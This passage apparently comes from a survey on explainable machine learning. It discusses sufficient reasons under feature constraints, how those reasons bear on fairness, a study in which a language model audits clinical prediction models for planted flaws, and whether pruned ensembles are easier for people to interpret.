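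Excluding the impossible cell also makes $a=1$ (no prior offences) a sufficient reason for $h_1$'s low-risk rating, although $h_1$ never tests $a$. This is correct because everyone with no prior offences has $b=0$, and $h_1$ rates everyone with $b=0$ as low risk. But the reason describes a regularity in $h_1$'s decisions rather than a step in its computation.

### When the excluded inputs are real people

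Leaving out impossible defendants does not weaken a reason, because no real person is excluded who could be an exception to it. Filtering by a plausibility score or a confidence threshold may leave out real people, and some of them could be exceptions.

Suppose again that a bank approves incomes above 40,000 but requires 60,000 from recent arrivals, and that the guarantee region contains no recent arrivals. An established resident who earns 50,000 gets a loan. Within the region, an income of 50,000 is a sufficient reason by itself for both the surrogate and the bank's model. Over all applicants, the sufficient reason is an income of 50,000 together with not being a recent arrival. The shorter reason does not reveal the stricter rule for recent arrivals, even though the surrogate and the proof are both correct.

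The bound on how much of a group a region can miss also limits how often a reason from a regional surrogate fails. If the region leaves out a share $\alpha$ of future inputs, and the reason's conditions apply to a share $p$ of all future inputs, the reason can fail for at most $\alpha/p$ of the people who meet its conditions. With $\alpha=0.05$ and a reason that applies to one applicant in ten, it could fail for up to half of those applicants. Anyone who publishes such a reason should therefore publish the region with it.

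In an extreme case, the region contains only defendants with no prior offences. Every decision in it is then "low risk", so the empty set of features is a sufficient reason for each one.

### What feature constraints do to reasons

Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, study rules such as "only women can be pregnant", which make some inputs impossible. They prove that every sufficient reason over the whole input space contains one that is sufficient over the possible inputs. Excluding impossible inputs can therefore shorten the shortest reason for a decision but never lengthen it.

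Gorji and Rubin had proved a similar result and tested it on a decision tree that predicts how patients recover from head injuries. For one patient, the path through the tree had five conditions, and the shortest reason over the whole input space had four. The tree recorded each age group as a separate yes/no feature, so that space included patients who belonged to two age groups. Once they ruled out such cases, the patient's age group, motor response and pupil reaction were enough to determine the prediction. As in Murtovi's diagram for Iris flowers, the path was easy to follow but longer than necessary. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* warns against accepting Rudin's case for inherently interpretable models without scrutiny, and these unnecessary conditions are one practical reason for caution.

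Constraints can also greatly increase the number of reasons. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a classifier returns the value of its last feature. With 21 features, each 0 or 1, the constraint makes the last one 1 exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are 1. If all 21 are 1, any ten of the first 20 are a sufficient reason for the decision, which gives 184,756 reasons in addition to the value of the last feature.

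To remove the others, Cooper and Amgoud discard any reason if another one covers all the same possible inputs and more. In the example, for defendants with no prior offences, $b=0$ covers everyone with up to three, while $a=1$ covers only those with none, so only $b=0$ remains. This rule uses only inputs that satisfy the constraints, so two models that agree on all of those still get the same reasons.

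The extra condition makes reasons harder to compute. Checking that a set of values is sufficient is co-NP-complete, as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Checking that no other reason covers more is $\Pi_2^P$-complete, one level higher in the standard hierarchy of hard problems. The algorithm must show that every other candidate set of values is ruled out by some input, so it runs one search inside another. With $n$ features, it can find one such reason by solving this nested problem at most $n$ times. These are worst-case results, and reasons may be much easier to compute for small surrogates.

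Cooper and Amgoud also propose seven properties that an explanation method should have. For example, it should give a reason for every decision, and no reason should contain an unnecessary condition. Only one of the methods they compare has all seven. It applies the coverage rule, removes unnecessary conditions and keeps one of several reasons that cover the same inputs.

Checking each reason only against a sample takes less computation. It can be done in polynomial time using only the model's outputs, but the resulting reasons can contradict one another. Suppose that, based on the sample, a mouse is a mammal because it milks its young, and an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so the two reasons imply opposite decisions for it. Reasons that hold for every possible input can't conflict, because the model would have to make two different decisions for the same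 input.

### Reasons that involve a protected feature

The choice of inputs can also determine whether a decision looks discriminatory. Cooper and Bousdira call a decision unfair if every reason that survives the coverage rule includes a protected feature, such as gender or race.

In one example, a free training course accepts people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave. Over all combinations of these two features, the only reason for accepting an applicant includes not being on maternity leave, which is a protected feature. But only employed people can be on maternity leave. When the impossible combination of being unemployed and on maternity leave is excluded, being unemployed is sufficient for acceptance and the decision is fair.

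Their adoption example shows the opposite. An agency records separately whether the child has the same race as each parent, and whether the parents have the same race as each other. It approves an adoption if the child matches both parents, or if the child matches neither and the parents match each other. When all three people have the same race, the only reason over the whole space is that the child matches both parents, which Cooper and Bousdira treat as legitimate. However, if any two of the matches hold, the third must hold too, so among the combinations that can occur, the agency approves exactly the couples who share a race. The only reason is then that the parents match, and the agency rejects every mixed-race couple.

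A surrogate that is faithful over the whole input space wouldn't reveal this by itself, because it has the same reasons as the agency's rule. An auditor who computed those reasons over all combinations would get the same harmless answer from both. The auditor also has to exclude the impossible combinations from the search.

A protected feature can be a reason for a decision even when the model never uses it. In another of their examples, a company lets employees work from home if they have recently taken parental leave, except for part-time employees who took leave both before and after the birth. The rule doesn't use gender. But the company requires women who give birth to take both kinds of leave, and part-time men can't take both. So no part-time woman can work from home, and the only reason for refusing one who took leave is that she is a woman who works part-time.

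This is consistent with Rudin's rejection of "because they are black" as an explanation of a model that doesn't use race. Every part-time woman gets the same decision, but black defendants of different ages and criminal records can get different predictions, so race alone would not be a sufficient reason for any of those predictions. The definition therefore rules out the explanation Rudin rejects, provided that the region includes black defendants who get different predictions. It still doesn't identify which features the model uses, so an auditor who wants to know that has to inspect the original model.

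### Finding planted flaws in clinical models

A correct account of a model is useful only if someone can learn something from it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether an auditor, the language model GPT-6 Astra rather than a person, could find known flaws.

They used data on about the first 11,700 patients in a large stroke trial to train four kinds of model for each of two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. They tested the models on the 7,686 patients who joined later. They then made three copies of each of the eight models and planted one flaw in each copy. The flaw was a group of patients whose risk the model underestimated, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value, such as an age of 69. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models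 three times. It could send inputs and receive predictions but couldn't see inside the models, and nobody told it that some contained planted flaws. It had to write a surrogate formula for each model and list any problems.

The surrogates came close to the models but were not faithful in the strict sense. They accounted for 97.6% of the variance in the models' log-odds, the scale on which the models add up risk, compared with 95.9% for surrogates specified by an analyst. The average error was 0.126 in log-odds, enough to move a predicted risk of 50% by about three percentage points. The formulas had a median of 128 terms, and Liu and Yang say a clinician could not read one at a glance.

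The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The results for the four kinds of model don't suggest that more faithful surrogates led to more discoveries:

| Kind of model | Variance in log-odds that the surrogates explained | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.5% | 15 of 18 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 99.0% | 18 of 18 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 97.7% | 18 of 18 |
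| Neural network | 94.1% | 18 of 18 |

The auditor missed only one of the 24 flaws, and it was in a logistic regression, the kind of model with the most faithful surrogates. This is weak evidence about how faithfulness relates to finding flaws, because it rests on a single miss, and that flaw was the smallest of the reversed effects. The auditor could also have found the other flaws through its queries, without the surrogates.

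The missed flaw was a reversed effect of visuospatial disorder, which changed the log-odds of 18% of patients by 0.58 on average. If the auditor's surrogates for this model had shown the normal effect, their average error would have been about 0.10. That alone would have raised the average error across the eight logistic regressions to 0.013, but the actual average was 0.010. So the surrogates probably didn't show the normal effect, and the auditor failed to report the abnormal one as a problem, which suggests that a reader can miss a flaw even when a surrogate describes it correctly.

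The auditor also reported many false or minor problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test the pair had set in advance. Most of those described real but small steps in the model, while 15% of all 1,089 described something Liu and Yang could not find in it. A script written to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24, and none of its reports failed the test, though the script's design made that almost certain.

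A correct description of a model also may not be true of patients. The auditor listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unaltered models, and only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs of features.

### Do people understand a smaller ensemble better?

Research on pruning mostly assumes that simpler models are more transparent. Vidal and Ferry call simplicity a "practical proxy for transparency", and most papers measure simplicity rather than transparency itself. *Free Lunch in the Forest* mainly reports the number of trees, agreement with the original model, accuracy and running time. Yajima and Matsui compare methods by the share of trees removed, fidelity and accuracy. Liu and colleagues count rules and the conditions in each rule, and present their extracted rules as a scorecard like those used in criminal justice and healthcare. None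 of these measurements can show whether reading the smaller model helps a person predict its decisions or notice its mistakes.

The assumption is plausible for large reductions. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. PACE's three-tree surrogate for FICO is well within that limit, while PINE's average of almost ten trees at $\alpha=0.8$ is just above it. But the limit is only a rough guide, because each tree contains several conditions and someone with the model on paper doesn't have to remember it all.

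Readers may also trust a surrogate more than they should. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* cites evidence that even experts tend to rely too much on explanations without a guarantee of faithfulness. A proof of faithfulness removes that risk inside the region, but readers who see the word "faithful" might forget that the proof covers only that region, or mistake the surrogate's trees for the original model's.

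Liu and Yang's design could test this with human readers. Researchers could plant a flaw in an ensemble, prune it without changing any decision, and give the original to one group of auditors and the pruned version to another. Both versions would contain the flaw, so any difference in how many auditors found it would come from the model's form. A third group could receive only the sufficient reasons for a set of decisions, which would show whether auditors need to see the trees.
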